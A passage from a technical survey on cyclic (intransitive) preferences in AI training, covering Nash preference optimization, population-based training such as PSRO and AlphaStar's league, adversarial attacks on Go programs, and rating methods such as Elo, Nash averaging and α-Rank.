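Most of these theorems assume that win rates are known exactly and that each output's probability can be adjusted separately. But a language model learns from sampled comparisons, and one change to its parameters affects many responses. Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for policies with shared parameters and noisy gradients, but their proof requires conditions on how the parameters control the policy, and these may not hold for a large network. It also leaves an error that depends on how well the network can represent the required updates.

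Sampling can be an obstacle even if every update is perfect. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which the reference policy almost never gives an important response. INPO samples from its own policy, so it may take a long time to discover that response. The number of comparisons it needs grows at least as fast as e^(1/(4τ)), which is about 12 at τ = 0.1 and about 72 billion at τ = 0.01. This is a worst case, but it means that lowering τ to get closer to the original equilibrium can make the equilibrium much harder to find.

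Their remedy is to train a second policy that looks for responses that the existing data barely cover. They tested a simplified version, DENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with three runs per setting. With INPO's default β, DENPO and INPO scored about the same. With β eight times as large and a weaker penalty, INPO's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 45.8% to 26.8%, below the starting model's 28.6%, while DENPO reached 47.9%. DENPO therefore tolerates much larger updates. But a reward model supplied the preferences in this experiment, so they contained no cycles, and the circling described in earlier sections cannot have caused INPO's collapse.

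None of these language-model experiments measured how far the final policy was from equilibrium, which would require finding the best opponent to it, or at least training a strong one against it. They measured win rates against a few other models, or benchmark scores, and a policy can improve on both without approaching an equilibrium. In Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments, for example, online DPO diverged in a small game where they could calculate exploitability, but on Gemma-3-4B it beat online IPO 52.8% of the time. The evidence that these methods converge when preferences are cyclic comes from proofs and small games. The language-model results show that several of them are good training methods, for reasons that may have little to do with cycles.

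### Sequential and multiplayer games

Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning from human feedback, which avoids mixing by having the players move in turn. A leader gives an output, and a follower sees it before replying. In the A, B, C game, the follower can always reply with the output that beats the leader's. This reply wins 90% of the time against A or B and 80% against C, so the leader does best by always choosing C, and the follower replies with A. Both policies are deterministic even though the preferences form a cycle. The follower can be used to revise a first answer, but the leader on its own is still highly exploitable.

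MNPO uses a multiplayer version of the preference game to train the policy against several opponents at once, which can be earlier versions of the policy or different models. Nan and colleagues describe it as an extension of two-player methods such as INPO. Playing against randomly selected past checkpoints gives the same expected payoffs as playing against their average, so the developer can train against the average without deploying it.

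## Training against a population of opponents

Researchers who train game-playing agents more often change the agent's opponents than its update rule, which the previous section covered. They save old policies and keep using them as opponents, so the agent still trains against strategies it has stopped using.

### How self-play forgets

In plain self-play, an agent trains only against the latest version of itself. Suppose an agent in the A, B, C game always chooses A. Training moves it to B and then to C, which loses to A 80% of the time. By then A no longer appears in the training games, so training doesn't penalise the agent for losing to it.

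In large games, an agent can forget how to beat an old strategy for a second reason. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so learning to counter a new strategy can overwrite what the network had learned about the old one. This can happen even if a single policy could beat both.

### Fictitious self-play

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, trains each new policy as a best response to a uniform mixture of all the earlier ones. If the first policy in the A, B, C game gives A, the next two give B, the next five give C, the next six give A, the next six give B and the next ten give C. The best response keeps rotating, but the runs tend to get longer because each new policy makes up a smaller share of the mixture. After 105 policies, the mixture is 36% A, 33% B and 30% C, and the best response to it wins 52.5% of the time. As with multiplicative weights, only the average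 of the policies approaches the equilibrium. Fictitious self-play extends the method to large games by using reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response.

A uniform mixture has two drawbacks. The agent plays many games against old opponents that it already beats almost every time. It also loses little reward by ignoring a rare but effective counter-strategy. An agent that always beats 99 past opponents and always loses to the hundredth has an average win rate of 99%, but anyone who finds the hundredth strategy can beat it every time.

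### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the developer choose the mixture. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with one policy and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against each other and record the win rates in a table.
2. Solve the table for an opponent mixture, for example the Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to these policies.
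3. Train a new policy as a best response to the mixture, drawing a frozen opponent from it for each game.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

Because the opponents are frozen, step 3 is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed target. In the A, B, C game, starting from A and using the equilibrium as the mixture, PSRO needs three rounds:

| Population | Equilibrium of the win table | Best response |
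|---|---|---|
| A | Always A | B |
| A, B | Always B | C |
| A, B, C | 4/11 A, 3/11 B, 4/11 C | None wins more than half the time |

Other mixtures turn PSRO into older algorithms. If the opponent is always the newest frozen policy, the result is iterated best response, which cycles forever. A uniform mixture of the frozen policies gives fictitious play, and an equilibrium mixture gives double oracle.

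Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every strategy first. Lanctot and colleagues point out that this happens even in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium can also be a poor mix of opponents to train against. In the second row of the table, the equilibrium gives A no weight, so the new policy trains only against B and loses to A. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the population a minimum probability of being chosen.

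The mixture of opponents that trains the best new policies need not be the hardest one to beat. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by using AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs, to search for two separate solvers, one to pick training opponents and one to evaluate the population.

Step 1 needs many more simulated games as the population grows, since 100 policies make 4,950 pairs. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove them. A more basic limitation is that the guarantee requires a true best response. If reinforcement learning fails to find a policy that beats the mixture, PSRO appears to have finished even though such a policy may exist.

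### AlphaStar's league

The best-known population method trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues call their population a league. It had 12 learning agents, which all began by imitating human games, and frozen copies of these agents regularly joined the league as new players. After 44 days it contained almost 900 players.

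The learning agents had three roles:

- **Main agents** are the ones the researchers wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. The league saved a copy once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then reset the exploiter to the imitation-trained starting point.
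- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. After each saved copy, they had a 25% chance of being reset.

An exploiter need not be a good all-round player. It only has to expose a weakness, which the main agents then learn to fix.

The league chose among past players using prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent. A larger p focuses more heavily on the hardest opponents. With p = 2, an agent that wins 99%, 70% and 30% of its games against three opponents plays the third 84% of the time, the second 16%, and the first almost never. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst win rate, whereas a uniform mixture maximises the average.

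A smaller experiment compared ways of choosing opponents, using one map, one of the game's three races and no exploiters. Elo measures average strength against a set of test agents. The last column shows each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
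| All past versions equally | 1143 | About 70% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1273 | About 70% |
| Half latest version, half prioritised | 1540 | About 70% |

Plain self-play scored only 21 Elo points below the half-and-half mix, a gap that means the mix would win only about 51% or 52% of games between them. But the self-play agent typically lost more than half its games to at least one of its own past versions. Training only against past versions fixed this forgetting but lowered Elo by several hundred points, presumably because the agent played so many games against weak opponents.

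Adding exploiters to the league helped further:

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance measures how well a league does against a rival league when both play their equilibrium mixtures. The Elo gains may be slightly overstated, because the test agents included early exploiters from the full league, and main agents that had trained with exploiters were better prepared for them.

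Counting only win rates of 70% or more, the final win table contained about 3,000,000 cycles of three that involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone. Main agents made up less than a third of the league, so they formed fewer triples. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) estimates that each main agent contributed about 86 saved players. On that estimate, about 2.5% of the triples with an exploiter were cycles, compared with 0.007% of the triples of main agents. The main agents had therefore improved with almost no cycles among them, in a game where cycles are easy to find.

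AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But they played under anonymous accounts, so the evaluation did not test how well people could exploit them over repeated games, as Vinyals and colleagues note.

### Keeping a league varied

The exploiters help only if they keep finding new strategies. In the TStarBot-X project at Tencent, Han and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaStar with far less computation, for one race (Zerg) and one map. They first copied the league's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but within five days nearly all the agents were building the same five types of unit.

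Han and colleagues blame the exploiters' resets. AlphaStar's exploiters could go from imitating humans to challenging the main agent in a day or two. On Tencent's hardware, the same training would have taken more than ten days. Exploiters that trained for less time could not catch up with the main agent, which never reset.

They solved this by giving exploiters better starting points. They trained six imitation models on human games that featured particular units or tactics, and used them to initialize some exploiters. Other exploiters continued from earlier ones. One kind of exploiter picked a predecessor that won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, so that it was beatable but still worth developing. The new league used a much wider range of units, and its main agent won at least 13 of 14 games against three strong amateur players, one ranked diamond and two master.

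Some of the original narrowness may come from the game itself, since Han and colleagues found that AlphaStar also relied on just four types of unit in its published games between two Zerg players. Strong exploiters also caused a problem. For a while, one exploiter often walled off its base and then attacked with flying units. The main agent learned to build anti-air defences whenever it saw a wall, before it had seen any sign of flying units.

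A second Tencent team, Huang, Wu and colleagues, reported in 2023 that exploiters can stop being useful even when they get as much computation as the alternative. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, they rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. Finding a weakness by searching the whole space of strategies becomes harder as the main agent improves.

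ROA-Star keeps some exploiters that search freely and adds others that each work on a particular build order. Some of the new exploiters start from the current main agent and refine a build order that already wins often. Others start from the imitation model and learn build orders that the main agent executes badly. ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict what the opponent is building and rewards them for scouting.

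After ten days of training with equal resources, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents against every player from both leagues.

| Measure | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |

The AlphaStar copy had an average win rate of 70%, but at least one player beat it 99% of the time. The two leagues differed in several ways, but in separate five-day runs the new exploiters raised the worst win rate even without opponent prediction.

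ROA-Star also played repeated games against the same opponents, which AlphaStar's evaluation had avoided. Three professionals each played it 20 times and looked for weaknesses. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned, and it finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. None of them found a strategy that beat it consistently.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Simple self-play has produced superhuman agents in games such as Go, which is surprising if cycles can be so numerous. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes an explanation. It compares a game's strategies to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that skill level. Strategies of middling skill form huge cycles, while the best and worst form few. An agent that starts with enough skill can therefore improve without dealing with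 most of the cycles.

#### Very long cycles in Go

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains enormous cycles by using strategies that communicate through their moves. Suppose each player can send n bits before the result is settled. We can then give 2^n strategies different identity numbers and choose any table of which strategy should beat which. Each strategy first plays moves that encode its number, then decodes its opponent's number and looks up the result. The strategy that should lose resigns, so the wins match the table. If the table contains a cycle through all 2^n strategies, the game does too.

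On a 19 × 19 board, each player can take one half and fill 180 points in any order without capturing a stone. There are 180! possible orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.6 bits, enough to produce any payoff table for 47 strategies.

Nobody would play Go like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect such strategies to fall at intermediate skill levels, where the spinning top is widest. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that they become rarer as skill increases.

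#### How large a population needs to be

They also connect the width of the top to the population size needed for guaranteed progress. Suppose strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Cycles can then occur only within a layer. At each step, training replaces one member of the population with a new strategy that beats every current member.

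The new strategy can't come from below the population's highest layer, because it would lose to the members there. It can come from the same layer, but only until the population contains that whole layer, since no strategy beats itself. The next one must then come from a higher layer. A population at least as large as the layer therefore can't get stuck in it. If the layers also get smaller towards the top, the same population is large enough for every higher layer. A population of one, as in plain self-play, has this guarantee only where there are no cycles.

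A population that starts below the widest layer must be as large as that layer. This would be infeasible in Go, which has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. All members of a cycle must lie in one layer, so if Go had this structure, its widest layer would be at least that large. The theorem is useful only for agents that start above the widest layer, and Czarnecki and colleagues argue that imitating humans or using search can put them there. Even then, nobody knows how large the layers are without solving the game.

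Real games don't divide this neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues also define looser groups. They find a Nash equilibrium, put the strategies it uses into the top group, remove them, and repeat with the rest. If a population contains a whole group, any strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher group.

#### Tests on nine games

To test the hypothesis, they analysed StarCraft II and eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. For each board game, they generated about 1,000 agents by varying how far a search algorithm looked ahead, and included agents that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used AlphaStar's table of win rates between agents.

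In all nine games the groups were largest at middling skill. The researchers then simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above some critical size reached the best strategies in almost every game. In an artificial game made entirely of cycles, no population size was enough. In Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, the groups kept growing with skill.

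These tests are weaker evidence for large games. On a tiny board, deep search plays almost perfectly, and perfect players cannot form a cycle because none of them can lose. The StarCraft data come from agents trained to beat one another, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape they found describes AlphaStar's league rather than StarCraft itself.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

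A later counterexample came from full-size Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The agent used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and won more than 97% of their games when KataGo played at superhuman settings.

The adversary is a poor Go player, but it lures KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo fails to detect that the group is about to be captured. This is called the cyclic attack, after the ring. The wins also form a cycle: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

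Wang and colleagues present this result as evidence against the claim that comparisons involving highly skilled players are mostly transitive. It rules out strict layers, in which KataGo could never lose to a player so far below it. It is consistent with the looser version, in which a higher group does at least as well as a lower one when both choose their best mixtures, but a weak strategy can still beat a particular strong one. The looser version offers little protection in practice, because people deploy a single program. The tests on board games could not have found this kind of weakness, because none of the sampled agents had trained to exploit a particular opponent.

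#### Attempts to fix the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them.

KataGo's developers added examples of the cyclic attack to its training. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer did not help either, as a version of the cyclic attack beat the new program in 78% of games.

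The remaining defence resembles a small league. For nine rounds, the researchers trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved program. The final program still beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, used a version of the cyclic attack to win 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. The training made attacks harder, since this adversary won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move.

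Keeping old opponents therefore prevented forgetting but did not make the program safe against opponents it had never trained against. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. They suggest PSRO as a possible remedy but did not test it.

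### Populations and language models

Some recent work uses language models to write the players in a population. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) keeps the PSRO loop but replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each best response as a program. In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both the policies and the environments that test them, and policies and environments play a zero-sum game. The mixture of policies has to handle the whole population of environments, not only the newest. Both methods rely on results that a program can check.

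The second trains the language model itself, as MNPO from the previous section does. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), the paper that introduced MNPO, argues that training against several opponents makes the updates less noisy and represents varied preferences better than training against one. MNPO is the closest of the three methods to AlphaStar's league, but it uses preference judgements to decide who wins.

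The same mathematics applies directly to preference training, because the preference game is also a symmetric zero-sum game. Fictitious play and PSRO need only win rates, so they work the same way whether a referee or a judge decides who won. A model's average win rate against older checkpoints could hide a heavy loss to one of them, as it did in StarCraft.

A StarCraft agent can watch its opponent and adapt. TStarBot-X's main agent built anti-air units against one exploiter and detectors for hidden units against another, so a single agent could beat opponents whose strategies formed a cycle. But a language model normally writes its response without seeing the rival's, so the best it can do against all three outputs in the A, B, C game is to tie.

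This makes AlphaStar's way of choosing opponents risky for preference training. Suppose a policy trains against frozen players that always give A, B and C, with opponents chosen by the (1 − x)^p rule with p = 2. When the policy gives A, it mostly meets B, so its best response is to switch to C. It then mostly meets A and switches to B, after which it mostly meets C and returns to A. The policy keeps cycling even though all the old opponents are still in the population. PSRO avoids this by returning a mixture of policies, which a developer would have to deploy as several models or train one model to imitate.

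An exploiter's wins are also harder to trust here than in StarCraft, where the rules define winning and a win therefore exposes a real weakness. With a model judge, the exploiter may instead have found a flaw in the judge, such as a preference for long answers or for the one shown first. Training the main model against that exploiter would teach it to exploit the same flaw, so people or a different judge would need to check an exploiter's wins before its responses entered the population.

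Filling the win table also takes many judgements. Comparing every pair of 100 checkpoints on 800 prompts, in both orders of presentation, would take almost eight million. That might be feasible with a small model judge, but not with people.

There is also little reason to expect preference cycles to narrow as responses improve, because people who want different things can keep disagreeing however good the responses become. In a game such as Go, cycles can narrow because better players move towards perfect strategies, which guarantee the best result the rules allow against any opponent. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements, described in an earlier section, were most often cyclic when the models it compared were close in quality, as they would be in a well-trained population.

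## Measuring progress when wins form cycles

Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints during training. The second beats the first 80% of the time, the third beats the second 80% of the time, and the first beats the third 80% of the time. These wins form a cycle, so each new checkpoint can beat the one before it without training making any overall progress.

Comparing every checkpoint with the starting model would not reveal the problem, because the starting model loses to all three checkpoints in the table below by growing margins.

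| Probability that the row beats the column | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The win rate against the starting model rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, and a chart of it would show steady improvement.

### What Elo reports

Elo, the rating system used in chess, is a Bradley–Terry model that updates after every game. It predicts that player i beats player j with probability

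1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_i − r_j)/400)),

where r_i and r_j are their ratings. The winner then gains points from the loser, and gains more if the win was unexpected. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings rank players by average win rate, as in any Bradley–Terry fit.

Each of the three checkpoints has an average win rate of 50% against the three, counting a game against itself as a tie. Without the starting model, Elo gives them equal ratings and so predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one checkpoint in each pair actually wins 80% of the games. With the starting model included, the averages become 57.5%, 60.0% and 61.3%, so Elo ranks the checkpoints in the order they were trained.

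As with reward models, the ratings depend on which pairs are compared. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that this happens whenever no set of ratings can match all the win probabilities. If the developer compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, the three ratings settle near 0, 241 and 482. Elo then predicts that the third checkpoint beats the first 94% of the time, but the true rate is 20%. These ratings fit both recorded results exactly, so a perfect fit is not evidence against a cycle.

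Like the reward model in the colour example, Elo can go wrong even without a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies tables of win rates in which player A narrowly beats both B and C, and B beats C by a wide margin. If A wins 55% of games against each opponent and B wins 95% against C, B has the highest average win rate and gets the top rating, despite its losing record against A.

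Three Go programs formed a cycle. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version won every game against the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, fitted Elo to results from these and five other programs. The Elo fit predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups. Adding a cyclic term with two numbers per player corrected both predictions.

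### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose rating each agent against an equilibrium mixture of agents instead of a plain average. The mixture comes from a version of the preference game in which agents replace outputs and the payoff is the log-odds of winning. An agent's rating, called its Nash average, is its average log-odds of winning against this mixture.

In the example, the equilibrium gives the starting model no weight because it loses to everything else. The other three checkpoints form an even cycle, so each gets one third of the weight. A win rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so every checkpoint in the cycle has a Nash average of (1.39 − 1.39 + 0)/3 = 0. The starting model's Nash average is (−1.39 − 2.20 − 2.94)/3 = −2.18. Training improved on the starting model, but none of the later checkpoints is better overall than the others.

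Nash averaging also copes with duplicates. Suppose the developer saves checkpoint 3 twice:

| | Average win rate | With a copy of 3 | Nash average | With a copy of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 21.3% | 18.0% | −2.18 | −2.18 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 62.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 61.3% | 59.0% | 0 | 0 |

The copy adds an opponent that checkpoint 1 beats and checkpoint 2 loses to. Checkpoint 1 goes from worst of the three to best, although no policy has changed. The equilibrium only splits checkpoint 3's one-third weight between it and its copy. This matters for training runs because checkpoints saved close together are often nearly identical.

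The main drawback is that every agent with positive weight in the equilibrium gets the same rating. When Balduzzi and colleagues re-evaluated 20 agents on 54 Atari games, a human baseline tied for first with the best programs. The researchers take this as a sign that the programs had not yet surpassed people. But the tie holds on the equilibrium's particular mixture of games, and any agent in the equilibrium would have tied in the same way.

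Small changes in the table can also cause large jumps in the equilibrium and the Nash averages. Suppose checkpoint 1 beats checkpoint 3 only 51% of the time. The equilibrium is then about 49% checkpoint 1, 1% checkpoint 2 and 49% checkpoint 3, and all three still have a Nash average of 0. If the 51% falls to 49%, checkpoint 3 beats both other checkpoints and gets all the weight. Checkpoint 2's Nash average drops to −1.39, even though none of its own results changed. Balduzzi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that an equilibrium of a slightly wrong table is still almost unbeatable in the true one.

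A table can have several equilibria, for example when it contains duplicates. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one that spreads its weight most evenly, which is always unique. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises a further objection for benchmarks, where the equilibrium also determines how much each task counts. The equilibrium may depend on a few tasks and ignore the rest of the data, and the evaluator cannot make an important task count for more.

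Using log-odds also changes the equilibrium slightly. For the A, B, C matrix, Nash averaging gives weights of about 38%, 24% and 38%, while the preference game, which uses win rates, gives 36%, 27% and 36%. Log-odds become infinite if one side wins every game, as in the Go example, so the evaluator has to cap them or use win rates.

### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rate agents by how long an evolving population would keep using them. At first everyone in a population of m individuals uses the same agent. One individual then switches to another agent, chosen at random, and the newcomer either spreads to everyone or dies out. It takes over with probability

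(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where Δ is the newcomer's payoff against the old agent minus the old agent's payoff against it. Here α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying, and has nothing to do with the moving reference in the section on repeated training.

For a newcomer that wins 80% of the time, Δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With m = 50 and α = 10, it takes over the population with probability 0.998, while a newcomer that loses 80% of the time almost never does. A population using the starting model soon switches to one of the checkpoints and never returns. It then cycles from checkpoint 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, moving between them at equal rates. Each model's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it, which is 0 for the starting model and 1/3 for each checkpoint.

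The scores depend on α. The starting model gets about 19% with α = 0.01 and less than 1% with α = 0.1. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing.

When α is large, α-Rank scores depend only on which strategy wins each matchup, not on the margin. A cycle of 51% wins therefore gets the same scores as a cycle of 99% wins, and a small error that reverses a close result can change the scores completely. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, α-Rank gives each option 1/3, but the Nash equilibrium is 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. The equilibrium is a strategy that is hard to beat, whereas α-Rank describes which strategies keep returning.

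α-Rank is also sensitive to duplicates. If the developer adds a copy of checkpoint 3, a population using checkpoint 2 has two possible successors and leaves it twice as fast. Checkpoint 1's score rises to 40%, and checkpoint 2 and both copies of checkpoint 3 get 20% each.

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied α-Rank to 56 checkpoints of AlphaZero playing chess. The last checkpoint scored highest, at 0.39, and most of the leaders came from late in training. But the checkpoint from 86.4% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later ones. As the researchers added checkpoints in order, some old ones that had dropped out of the top group returned to it, under both α-Rank and Nash averaging. We would expect cycling to cause such returns, although sampling error in close results could also cause some of them.

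### Ratings for language models

Leaderboards such as LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers, usually rank models with a Bradley–Terry fit. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider replacing the ranking with a maximal lottery, the equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are win rates. The models with positive probability form a top tier. In the example, this tier is checkpoints 1, 2 and 3, each again with probability one third.

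The lottery can change abruptly with the mix of users. In an example by Khalaf and colleagues, 80% of English speakers prefer the first of three models to the second, the second to the third, and the first to the third. Spanish speakers agree on the first two comparisons, but 80% of them prefer the third model to the first. The lottery gives the first and third models 49.5% each if English speakers have 49% of the weight, but gives the first model 100% if they have 51%.

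Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose choosing the mixture of models with the highest worst-case win rate across groups. When they divided LMArena's votes by language, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version spread its probability over four models and did better for the worst-served language group.

Voting rules offer another approach. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares two models by counting the tasks on which each does at least as well as the other. Adding a third model to the leaderboard can't change that result, though it can change their average win rates. But if the majorities form a cycle, this rule produces no winner.

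The Kemeny–Young rule chooses the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements, so it always gives at least one ranking. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), language models evaluated one another's answers, and this rule matched human rankings better than the alternatives tested. For the three checkpoints, the orders 3-2-1, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2 tie, because each contradicts one of the three results by the same margin. Any program that prints a single ranking has broken the tie arbitrarily.

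All these methods average over prompts or treat the tasks as fixed. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) use a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses the prompt, scoring higher when the models' answers differ more in quality. In a simulation where each new model had to top the ratings, Elo steered development towards the skill most common among the prompts, while ratings based on the game's equilibrium kept a wider range of skills. The researchers also rated real models, but they used a Gemini judge, which may favour Gemini's answers.

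With three players, different equilibria can give different ratings, so the evaluator needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice by using a broader kind of equilibrium in which the players can coordinate. An agent's rating is how much a player would gain by always switching to that agent, and the method makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. The ratings are unique, and adding a duplicate agent does not change them. On the checkpoint table, however, all three members of the cycle still get 0.

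None of these ratings can rank the three checkpoints, because their wins form a cycle. The developer has to look at the table to measure whether training is cycling.

### Splitting the table into scores and a cycle

The method that split the A, B, C matrix into a ranking and a cycle also works on a win table. Each checkpoint's score is its average log-odds of winning. The ranking and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole table.

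For the three checkpoints alone, every score is zero and the cyclic part makes up 100% of the table. If we add the starting model, it scores −1.63, the checkpoints score 0.35, 0.55 and 0.74, and the cyclic share falls to 32%. The cycle is as strong as before, but the table now includes three large wins over a weak opponent. The cyclic share can therefore be low over a whole training run even if the policy is only cycling by the end, so the developer should repeat the calculation on recent checkpoints alone.

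The cyclic part can also be nonzero when there is no cycle, as it is for the earlier judge with probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The split measures how badly scores fit the win rates, and only the win rates show whether there is a cycle.

Bertrand and colleagues instead split the log-odds into planes like those of the general preference model, without fixing the scores in advance. They prove that each plane, apart from borderline cases, describes either a complete ranking or a cycle through all the players, and that at most one plane describes a ranking. They call a game mainly cyclic if its largest plane describes a cycle.

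### A test for cycling during training

#### Fill in the whole table

As suggested in the section on repeated training, the judge can compare every pair of saved checkpoints. Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders on 200 prompts would take 76,000 judgements. If the policy completes a cycle every 12 rounds and the developer saves it every 12 rounds, the saved policies will be nearly identical, so it is better to vary the gaps between checkpoints.

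A circling policy loses to some older checkpoints and eventually ties with those from a full lap earlier. A loss to an old checkpoint doesn't show that the policy is circling, because overfitting would also cause it. A closed loop of wins is much stronger evidence, but it still doesn't prove that the judge's preferences between individual responses are cyclic. Each checkpoint might be best on a different kind of prompt, which could produce a Condorcet cycle in the averages across prompts.

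The win rates can rule this explanation out. If every judge ranks the responses to each prompt consistently, the three win rates around a loop add up to at most 2, as with the Condorcet paradox, however much judges and prompts differ. In the example they add up to 2.4, so some judgements on the same prompt must form a cycle. A sum of 2 or less leaves both explanations open.

#### Check whether noise could produce the loop

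As an earlier section showed, three equally good options form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. Twenty equally good checkpoints would contain about 285 cyclic triples out of 1,140, so finding a few cycles with narrow win margins is weak evidence of real intransitivity.

To test one loop chosen in advance, the developer can divide the sum of its three log-odds by that sum's standard error. If n independent comparisons give a win rate p, the variance of its log-odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)). With 100 comparisons per pair, the loop of 80% wins has a sum of 4.16 and a standard error of 0.43, which is far too large a sum to be chance. A loop of 53% wins has a sum of 0.36 and a standard error of 0.35, which noise could easily produce. Reaching two standard errors for the 53% loop would take about 370 comparisons per pair.

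The developer can test the whole table by fitting Bradley–Terry scores, simulating many tables from them with the same number of comparisons, and checking how often the simulated cyclic part is as large as the real one. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, derive formal tests of this kind for numerical results, such as point margins in basketball. They also prove that no such test can work if the compared pairs form a tree, as they do when each checkpoint is compared only with its predecessor. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) separates the transitive and cyclic parts using win counts directly, so pairs with few comparisons have less influence.

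Close matchups account for most of the games needed to rank policies. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei et al., 2019) shows that the number of games needed to compute α-Rank correctly grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap between payoffs. At two standard errors, distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50% takes about 100 comparisons, and distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 10,000. The paper's algorithm needs fewer games because it samples only the pairs that are still uncertain, but it would never finish if a pair were exactly tied.

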